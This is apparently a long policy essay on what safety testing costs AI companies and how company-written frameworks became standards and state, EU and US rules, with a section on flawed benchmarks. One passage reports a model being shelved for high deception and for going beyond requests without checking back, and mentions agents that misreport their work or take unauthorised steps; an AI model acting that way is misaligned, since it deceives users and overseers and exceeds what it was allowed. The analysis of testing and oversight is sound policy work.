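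These costs could easily exceed the testers' pay. If ten employees had worked on the tests full-time for seven months, at a cost to the company of $500,000 a year each, the total would have been about $2.9 million. All these numbers are assumptions, but with costs on that scale, the testers' pay might be a small part of the total. Computing for the automatic tests would add more.

The seven-month delay between the end of training and the release also had a cost. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, each month that a $100 million model earns nothing costs them about $830,000, more than four times the highest estimate of the testers' pay. Over seven months the cost is about $5.8 million. This excludes lost sales and the risk that a competitor releases a similar model first, which may matter more than the return on capital to a company in a race.

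Testing caused only part of the seven-month delay before GPT-4's release. OpenAI spent much of that time adjusting the model's behaviour, which also made it more accurate and easier to sell. Even if the company had ignored safety, it would have needed some time to prepare a product. The delay due to testing is the extra time beyond what OpenAI would have spent on the product anyway, and outsiders cannot work that out from the seven-month total.

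### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Other outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the newspaper's eight sources, whom *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes only as people familiar with the matter. The sources also said that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to the tests. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one who was still testing for OpenAI called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

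OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. This is plausible, because once a company has turned an expert's discovery into an automatic test, it can run that test on the next model without bringing the expert back. But automation saves time mainly on known dangers. OpenAI wrote in its own paper on external red-teaming that human testers are particularly valuable when a model has new abilities for which no reliable benchmark exists.

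No expert spent more than about 40 hours testing GPT-4, so a tester could in principle put in the same hours within a week. But a week would not leave time for OpenAI to fix what the experts found and let them try again, and the security testers saw GPT-4 improve over several such rounds. Short testing can still reveal dangers, but it gives the company less chance to fix them before release.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) links the cut to competition, as the other reports do. OpenAI would have had little reason to shorten testing if delay did it no harm, so the cut suggests that testing burdens companies mainly by taking time. It also shows how little the policies of 2023 did to make companies spend that time. Neither the White House commitments nor Biden's executive order set a minimum testing period, which Shevlane and colleagues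 had suggested, and by April 2025 Trump had revoked the order.

### Tests that need scarce experts

Some newer tests cost much more than a set of exam questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that good benchmarks become more expensive as models improve. In their model, the power of a test question to tell the best systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models have already learned to expect it. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability are equal. If every leading model can answer a question, or none can, it says little about which model is best. If z is 0.5, because the question has partly leaked into training data, for example, it loses half its power.

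As models improve, benchmark makers need harder questions, which fewer people can write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They cite data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour, which they say show a premium for work that needs the most judgement. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark at the limit of expert knowledge, offered $500,000 in prizes for its questions in 2024, two and a half times the highest estimate for the GPT-4 testers' pay.

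Esposito and Zhang also explain why companies might spend too little on such tests. A benchmark maker pays the full cost of a better test but gets only part of the benefit, because customers, competitors and governments can use the results too. If the maker captures a quarter of the benefit, it stops spending when one more dollar would still bring society four dollars of benefit. A low testing budget may therefore mean that the company would gain little from better tests, even when they are worth having.

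Their argument applies less well to dangerous capability evaluations. A benchmark that ranks the leading models has to get harder as they improve, but a test of whether a model can carry out a particular cyber-attack can stay at the same difficulty and remain useful until models pass it. After that, the company has the separate expense of testing whether its safeguards stop people from using the ability.

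Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, need more than questions. ARC's self-replication test of GPT-4, for example, needed its own software and a researcher at the keyboard. A human uplift trial, which tests whether a model helps people do a dangerous task, also needs a comparison group that works without the model. At the GPT-4 testers' rate of $100 an hour, paying 100 participants for 40 hours each would cost $400,000, more than ten times the fees for the whole HELM benchmark run of 2022. The organisers would also have to pay for a laboratory and for specialists to mark the results.

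The developer does not always pay for these tests. When a government institute tests a company's model, taxpayers cover much of the cost, and when METR, a nonprofit, does so, donors may cover it. The company still has to provide access and people to answer questions. The British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute started with £100 million, about 600 times the highest estimate for the GPT-4 testers' pay, though that budget was for a whole organisation with its own staff and research.

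### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in both respects. It was also better at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI had reason to think customers would want the product it was giving up. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to offer the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

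This is the best evidence that testing can cost a company a great deal. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and it lost whatever the model would have earned. The loss was smaller than the whole training cost because the company could apply what it had learned to later models. It released one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation delayed a new model by perhaps a month or two.

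OpenAI may also have avoided some losses by shelving the model. Business customers do not want an agent that misreports what it has done or takes unauthorised steps. The decision also came after a summer of reports about misbehaving AI systems, when another incident could have been especially damaging. A company with no interest in safety for its own sake might have made the same choice, so the case does not show how much profit OpenAI would give up for safety when the two clearly conflict.

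OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and enforced it by shelving the model. The White House had not requested the test behind that decision in its 2023 commitments, which left out deception and did not say what should follow from a bad result. The episode shows that testing can be expensive for companies, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that governments asked for a cheap form of it.

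There were other signs in 2026 that safety work was slowing the labs down. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking steps such as slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some training after security incidents. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. These requirements include containment and monitoring as well as tests, so not all of the delay comes from testing.

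Monitoring alone can be expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. This percentage has a different base from the 0.05% to 0.2% for GPT-4's testers, but it suggests a company can spend far more on continuous monitoring than on hiring experts to test its models before release.

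### Licences, liability and pauses

The alternatives that governments considered in 2023, such as liability, would probably have cost companies more than testing, though any estimate is rough. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion of damage, which Shevlane and colleagues would count as an extreme risk. If the company were liable for all of it, the expected cost would be $200 million, or 1,000 times the highest estimate for the GPT-4 testers' pay. In practice it would be lower, because victims would have to prove their case in court and a company cannot pay more than it has.

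A pause delays a company's work, and how much money it loses depends on whether competitors pause too. Under the assumptions used above for GPT-4, a six-month pause on a $100 million model would cost $5 million in lost returns. A company that stops alone may also lose customers and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI has said that its own pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company now wants labs to adopt the same rules, so that each knows what its competitors have to do. Like the wish for licensing in 2023, this could reflect concern about safety, an interest in holding back rivals, or both.

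A licence might require nearly the same tests as a voluntary commitment. The company would pay similar fees to similar experts, and the extra paperwork would be a small expense for a large lab, though not for a newcomer. A licence would be a greater burden mainly because an agency could refuse it or take months to decide. If the agency approved every model promptly, licensing would cost the big companies little more than keeping the voluntary commitments they made in 2023.

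Testing costs a company little when it chooses the tests, runs them while it is finishing the product anyway, and can release the model whatever the results, but it becomes expensive when work has to stop until the results are good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a poor result could leave a very large computing cluster without its planned work, which would cost far more than OpenAI paid the people who tested GPT-4.

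## How company methods entered standards and law, 2023 to 2026

A test result can stop a release only if someone has decided beforehand which results should stop it. Since 2023, AI companies have mostly made that decision themselves. A developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests its model against the threshold and publishes the plan as a safety framework. In under three years, this approach spread from one company's policy to an international pledge, a European code of practice and the laws of three American states. Governments also built their own tests, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

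### From one company to sixteen

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sets out a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic placed its models of the time at Level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give little practical help beyond what a search engine offers. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to test for this repeatedly during training, and to pause if a model reached a level before the company had the safeguards for it.

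ARC's evaluation team advised on the tests for autonomy. Otherwise Anthropic chose the tests, set the thresholds and judged the results, and its own board approved changes to the policy.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical risk in four areas: cyber-attack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used "critical capability levels" in a similar way.

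In these documents the companies set out what should follow from a bad result, which the government had not asked of them in the White House commitments of July 2023. But the companies could also change their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracked under the framework, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

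In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Companies could take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but they set the thresholds themselves, and no public body was responsible for checking them.

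Anthropic's idea became an international norm in eight months. This was the first step on the route from company practice to law that Schuett and colleagues had described in 2023.

### The industry's definition of red-teaming

Meanwhile, the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, was trying to settle what red-teaming meant. Its paper *What is Red Teaming?* defines the practice as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This covers testing a system's data, infrastructure and surrounding software as well as typing prompts. The paper's four case studies are all exercises that the Forum's founding companies had already carried out.

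More than 20 Microsoft specialists first probed the raw GPT-4 model, and more than 50 later tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on it, in weekly rounds. Microsoft then used the testers' examples as seeds for large automatic measurements. Anthropic's approach was closer to the security tradition. It first defined threat models with outside experts, then spent more than 150 hours over six months having biosecurity specialists test whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic also wanted to turn its findings into repeatable quantitative tests, similar to benchmarks.

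Anthropic called red-teaming "more art than science" and hoped to standardise it so that developers could compare models on a shared baseline. The Forum's account of earlier work was not always reliable. It greatly overstated the success of the automatic method by reporting that DeepMind's 500,000 machine-written questions drew offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot, when Perez and colleagues had found that only 3.7% of them did.

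The paper shows that companies were openly trying to write the standard for red-teaming. But a definition this general does not force anyone to adopt a company's methods, since a government could accept it and still require independent testers or a much longer exercise.

### Europe's law and the code behind it

The European Union was the first to turn the companies' approach into binding law. Its 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

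These duties took effect in August 2025, before European standards bodies had written protocols for them. Until those standards exist, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The final version appeared in July 2025.

The code's chapter on safety and security gives company frameworks a legal role. A developer that signs the code has to write a framework, define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, test its models against them and send its reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The developer still chooses most of the tests and thresholds, but it always has to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attack, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. In many cases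 it also has to bring in outside evaluators. An appendix requires it to show that its evaluations are reproducible and that their results hold outside the test. The AI Office can test a model itself, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies tried to influence both the law and the code. In June 2023 TIME magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. OpenAI said that the officials had asked for an overview of its approach to safety, and that it had commented on the draft law from experience. During the drafting of the code, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had their own workshops with the drafters while civil society groups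 had far less opportunity to speak. Developers would have to follow the code, which was an ordinary reason to consult them separately, but the workshops also gave them more chances to weaken it.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in full. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that at least one developer found the rules on testing easier to accept than those on copyright and transparency.

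### Three state laws

California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, before the current law. It would have required yearly outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models even if they weren't used in risky settings.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test against them and use outside assessors. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law leaves the thresholds and tests to developers, but calls on them to incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which the Frontier Model Forum exists to write. California can fine a developer for breaking its own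 published framework, so promising less in the framework reduces the risk of a fine under this part of the law.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. This is among the most direct evidence for the inheritance argument. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI argued that this would avoid duplicated and inconsistent rules. The proposal would also have let developers meet a state's legal requirements by signing a voluntary agreement.

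New York weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. According to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

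When Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the bill, ran for Congress, a political fund called Leading the Future campaigned against him. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it says it wants one national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours AI safeguards, so the industry was funding both sides.

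Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Their effect will depend on what the auditors have to examine, because an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own framework cannot object that the framework's thresholds are too high.

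| Step | Who chooses the tests | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, from 2023 | The developer | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outsiders it has invited |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The developer | The developer, with optional advice from governments | No public body |
| EU AI Act and code, 2025 | The developer, within rules on quality and four compulsory risks | The developer | The AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
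| California's SB 53, 2025 | The developer | The developer | The state, which can fine a developer for breaking its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | The developer | The developer | The state |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | The developer | The developer | Independent auditors, from 2028 |

Legislators changed who checks a framework much more than who writes it. It is largely true that, on thresholds, companies had the main say in what counts as an adequate test under these laws. They have less control over the checking, especially in Europe.

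### Tests that came before the standards

Abdu and Jacobs think the language of standards disguises this arrangement. They follow NIST in defining a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by subject experts and typically approved by a recognised professional organisation. Most standards are voluntary, so they work only if people accept them as legitimate. Standards bodies earn that acceptance through their procedures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for instance, has voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and a process for handling objections.

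In other industries, people agree on a standard before testing against it. A standard for bicycle helmets might specify how hard a blow a helmet has to absorb, and a laboratory would then hit helmets to see whether they comply. The laboratory does not decide how much protection is enough. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI tests "precede and, rhetorically, replace agreed-upon standards". A developer releases a test for bias or weapons knowledge, reports a good score and describes the result in the language of standards, although nobody outside the company has agreed what score is good enough.

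They think this transfers authority to the companies in several ways:

- A number looks objective, so readers overlook the choices behind it, such as whose safety the test covers and in which languages.
- Writing the test seems to prove that its makers are experts in the subject. OpenAI, for example, describes itself as leading the way in safety and cites its work on child safety, bias and elections, which are fields with experts of their own.
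- A test that companies can run on every model seems to work equally well for everyone it affects.

People who know how to measure AI models then make decisions that would once have involved specialists in civil rights, privacy or consumer protection. Abdu and Jacobs find the same confusion in government. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although evaluations were to be central to its work.

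They want governments to keep testing, but they want standards to come before evaluations. They also want procedures that involve specialists in each kind of harm, people whom the systems affect, and the wider public, as well as checks after release on whether a standard is achieving its purpose. They concede that standards bodies have problems too. Since about the 1980s, small groups of companies have avoided slow deliberation by writing standards among themselves, and large firms sometimes push for complicated standards that keep competitors out. Making AI tests more like standards would therefore not remove the companies' influence.

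Most of their evidence is language from company web pages, speeches and the published aims of government institutes. It shows that people talk about evaluations as if they were standards, but not that this misled a legislator into passing a weaker law. The state laws and the EU code are stronger evidence for their argument, because they require companies to measure themselves against thresholds that no public process has set. The EU explicitly lets a code stand in for standards that do not exist yet.

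The contrast with other industries is overstated. Testing before there is an agreed standard can be a normal early stage, as it was with the crash tests that Weidinger and colleagues describe. It becomes a problem if the companies' thresholds stay in place because nobody agrees on better ones.

### What Amodei asked the Senate for

The full text of Dario Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony does not support Abdu and Jacobs's reading of it as a case for delaying regulation. The testimony is one of the main examples in their essay.

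The second of three recommendations in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) is a "testing and auditing regime" in which new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. Amodei pointed out that legislation could go further than the White House commitments by making the tests mandatory for all models and requiring developers to meet standards before deployment. He warned that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", but said this might be necessary. He suggested that NIST, a public agency, oversee the process. The third recommendation is to fund the science of testing, which he described as immature.

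The essay's quotation also omits a sentence that changes its meaning. The quotation ends with Amodei's remark that funding measurement "makes these rigorous standards meaningful". In the testimony, "these" refers to the previous sentence, about giving America enough breathing room "to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". Amodei was asking for funding so that the government could enforce standards, not delay them. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported at the time that he had urged Congress to pass legislation.

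The testimony still supports a weaker version of their argument. Amodei treated AI safety largely as a problem of measurement, and his examples of measurement were Anthropic's own red-teaming and the tests ARC was developing. He told the senators about Anthropic's study of biological weapons and offered them a private briefing on it. If Congress had passed the law he described, the first tests would probably have come from the same small group of people. But he wanted a public body to supervise them, with the power to stop a release, which is very different from self-regulation.

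### Tests that governments built

Britain's AI Security Institute has also had some influence on evaluators outside government. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations. METR, whose methods had helped shape the British programme, later moved its work to Inspect. The institute also builds its own tests, including The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

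A government can learn things from such a test that it would not learn from a company's own report, but the institute has no legal power to demand a model. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not given it access to models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park the previous November. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Access remained voluntary but improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

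The government institutes also write guidance together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya, the United States and the EU. The network's *Best Practice* tells third-party evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, to inspect the questions by hand where possible, and to check automatic grading against human judgement. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

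This advice is demanding and addresses several criticisms of company benchmarks, but it covers only automated evaluations that already exist. According to the guidance, most evaluators will start by surveying public benchmarks, many of which are ready to use in Inspect and a similar Singaporean program called Moonshot. The guidance does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming, or studying whether a model helps people do harm. The network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably start with them. Although its members were independent of the companies when they wrote the guidance, their advice helps outsiders use the inherited format well and does little to replace it.

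### Washington's secret framework

American testing became more forceful and less open in 2026. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public disclosure of the tests and did not include every frontier company.

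On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses this process to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", so the government controls both the test and the threshold. Companies can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

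Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because companies had seen what could happen to one that did not cooperate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but notes that Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

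OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6. But it said it did not believe that such a process for government access "should become the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026).

The government's interruption of two product launches is strong evidence against the broadest version of the claim about company influence, since companies that controlled its testing would hardly have allowed it. But the government's power over Anthropic came from export controls, and the new benchmark probably played no part in the decision because it was not due until August. A government with legal power over a product can stop its release even if its tests are poor. Britain had better tests but lacked that power, so it could not have stopped a release.

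The companies had more influence over the framework that followed. Officials shared a draft with selected companies, which sent back changes, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. At a meeting in early August, the White House showed them the final version but did not let them photograph it. The framework has no process for reporting incidents to the public. A month before the September report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had described the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. It covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and only if they are state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. It does not clearly define either condition, and one person told Axios that the government was in effect saying to companies, "you know what I mean".

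Because of that vagueness, a developer first has to decide that its new model might qualify, which returns some of the NSA director's power to the companies. But the framework is stricter than earlier practice about which version of a model companies hand over. Officials encouraged them to provide one as close as possible to the planned release, whereas ARC never had the final GPT-4.

Companies left out of the preview knew much less about the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that these included most open-source developers, and argues that the secrecy favours the large firms that have read the rules. According to Fortune (2026), smaller and open-source labs fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That preference would benefit the big companies even if they never asked for it. Because the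 framework excludes open models, their developers avoid the review but also cannot get any such approval.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for Britain, whose institute depends on that sharing.

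The American testing centre has lost some of its independence. The June order gave it no role, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted, although it had been testing models since the Biden administration. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that some of its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Abdu and Jacobs worry mainly about companies taking over public evaluation, but a government can also use it for political ends, and if the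 tests are secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is happening.

### Capture or reliance on expertise

Companies may have gained this influence by steering officials towards rules that serve the industry, or officials may have relied on the only people who knew how to test frontier models. The second explanation was very plausible in 2023. The developers had the models, the staff and most of the experience, and there was no established threshold for help with biological weapons that a legislator could have adopted. A law that required companies to set and publish thresholds at least made them state what they would do.

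Governments' reliance on companies' expertise explains less over time. By 2025 the British institute had tested many models and public bodies had their own specialists, yet California and New York still let developers set the thresholds. New York's legislators had also written a rule against unreasonably dangerous releases, but it was removed before the law took effect. Keeping that rule would not have required companies' expertise. Political pressure is the more likely explanation, though state officials may also have worried about driving companies away or clashing with the federal government.

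The evidence for capture is therefore good in particular cases, mostly where companies and investors lobbied to weaken an existing proposal. The evidence that the framework idea itself came from capture is much weaker. Anthropic's policy tied tests to a pause that the White House had not demanded, and its chief executive had asked Congress for mandatory tests two months before the company published the policy.

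If the inheritance argument is right, companies should have the most influence where governments adopted existing tests, and the evidence partly fits. The state laws adopted the companies' frameworks and let developers set the thresholds, while the NSA director sets the threshold for the classified American benchmark. But the EU also adopted the companies' frameworks, and it added a regulator that can test models and impose fines. Who has legal authority and who controls access to the models seem to matter more than who invented the test.

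## Known flaws in benchmarks and red-teaming that policy took on, 2021 to 2026

Even a regulator with full legal powers and unrestricted access to a model depends on the quality of its tests. Researchers had described several flaws in benchmarks and red-teaming before governments turned to these methods in 2023, and have since measured those flaws and found others.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

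Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that general benchmarks lack construct validity, but they relied mainly on two examples. Bean and colleagues later checked how common the problem was. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models left 2,189 papers, and screening with a language model cut these to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

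Most of the papers (78%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from data that was easy to get. Such data can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model that does well on AIME may still fail when the numbers are larger.

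Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so another model's 83% may be due to chance. Just over half of the papers (53%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covered only conference papers, so it provides little evidence about tests that companies and governments keep private.

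Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticized benchmarks. They found these by starting with well-known critiques and following the citations in both directions. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, narrow coverage, commercial pressure and gaming. Because they looked for criticism, their review cannot show how many benchmarks are sound. Almost 55% of the publications came out in 2023 or later, so roughly 45 were available before governments made testing central to their plans.

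Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital that relied on the original score would have bought a system that mainly recognised patients doctors had already diagnosed.

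The White House acknowledged in July 2023 that evaluation science was unsettled, but did not specifically mention validity. The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough. These critics work at the European Commission's research centre but do not speak for the Commission. They published in February 2025, six months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

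The EU's code of practice, published that July, responded to this kind of criticism by requiring developers of the riskiest models to show that their results hold outside the test. That is a demanding standard, since only 31% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison to a more realistic setting.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A model can also get a better safety score by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with the capability score. Scores for truthfulness and for resistance to a fixed set of attacks rose with capability, while scores for bias and for resistance to changing attacks were much less closely linked to it. A company could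 therefore train a larger model, report better scores on the first kind of test and present a gain in capability as progress on safety.

More capable models did worse on tests of weapons risk. A dangerous capability evaluation should show this pattern, because the ability to help with weapons depends partly on general ability. The fault Ren and colleagues found therefore matters less for the tests that governments favoured in 2023 than for the tests a company would cite to show that its model behaves well.

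Desai and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with a larger set of benchmarks. They removed eight with unusable results and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the same models. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety quality often disagreed, and in some cases models that did well on one tended to do badly on another. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to each other.

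The format of a test sometimes mattered more than its subject. Two tests of gender bias from different benchmarks agreed less than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark did. Whether another language model graded the answers was also a better predictor of two benchmarks' similarity than whether they tested the same concept.

DecodingTrust-Fair, one of the tests that Desai and colleagues examined, shows how this can happen. The model must predict from a person's race, gender, education and other traits whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. Incomes do differ between groups, so a model whose predictions reflect real inequality more accurately may get a worse fairness score. The benchmark's rankings are indeed more strongly related to those of knowledge tests than to those of other bias tests.

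"Bias" may cover several largely unrelated qualities, so weak agreement among these benchmarks does not prove that they are badly made. But if the term does cover several qualities, a rule that requires a bias test lets a company choose which one it is judged on. Most of this evidence did not yet exist in 2023, so officials could not have considered it then. The main exception is the finding that BBQ, the popular bias benchmark, behaved like a reasoning test.

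### Which results companies publish

Companies also choose which benchmarks to mention. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the announcements for 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025 and counted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. A customer comparing two companies' models would often find few tests in common beyond a handful of popular ones such as GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

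Some of this variety is harmless. A company that sells a coding model has good reason to report coding tests, and developers have had little time to adopt a benchmark published in November. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, which contain much of what developers publish about safety, so their figures are a better guide to advertising than to safety reporting.

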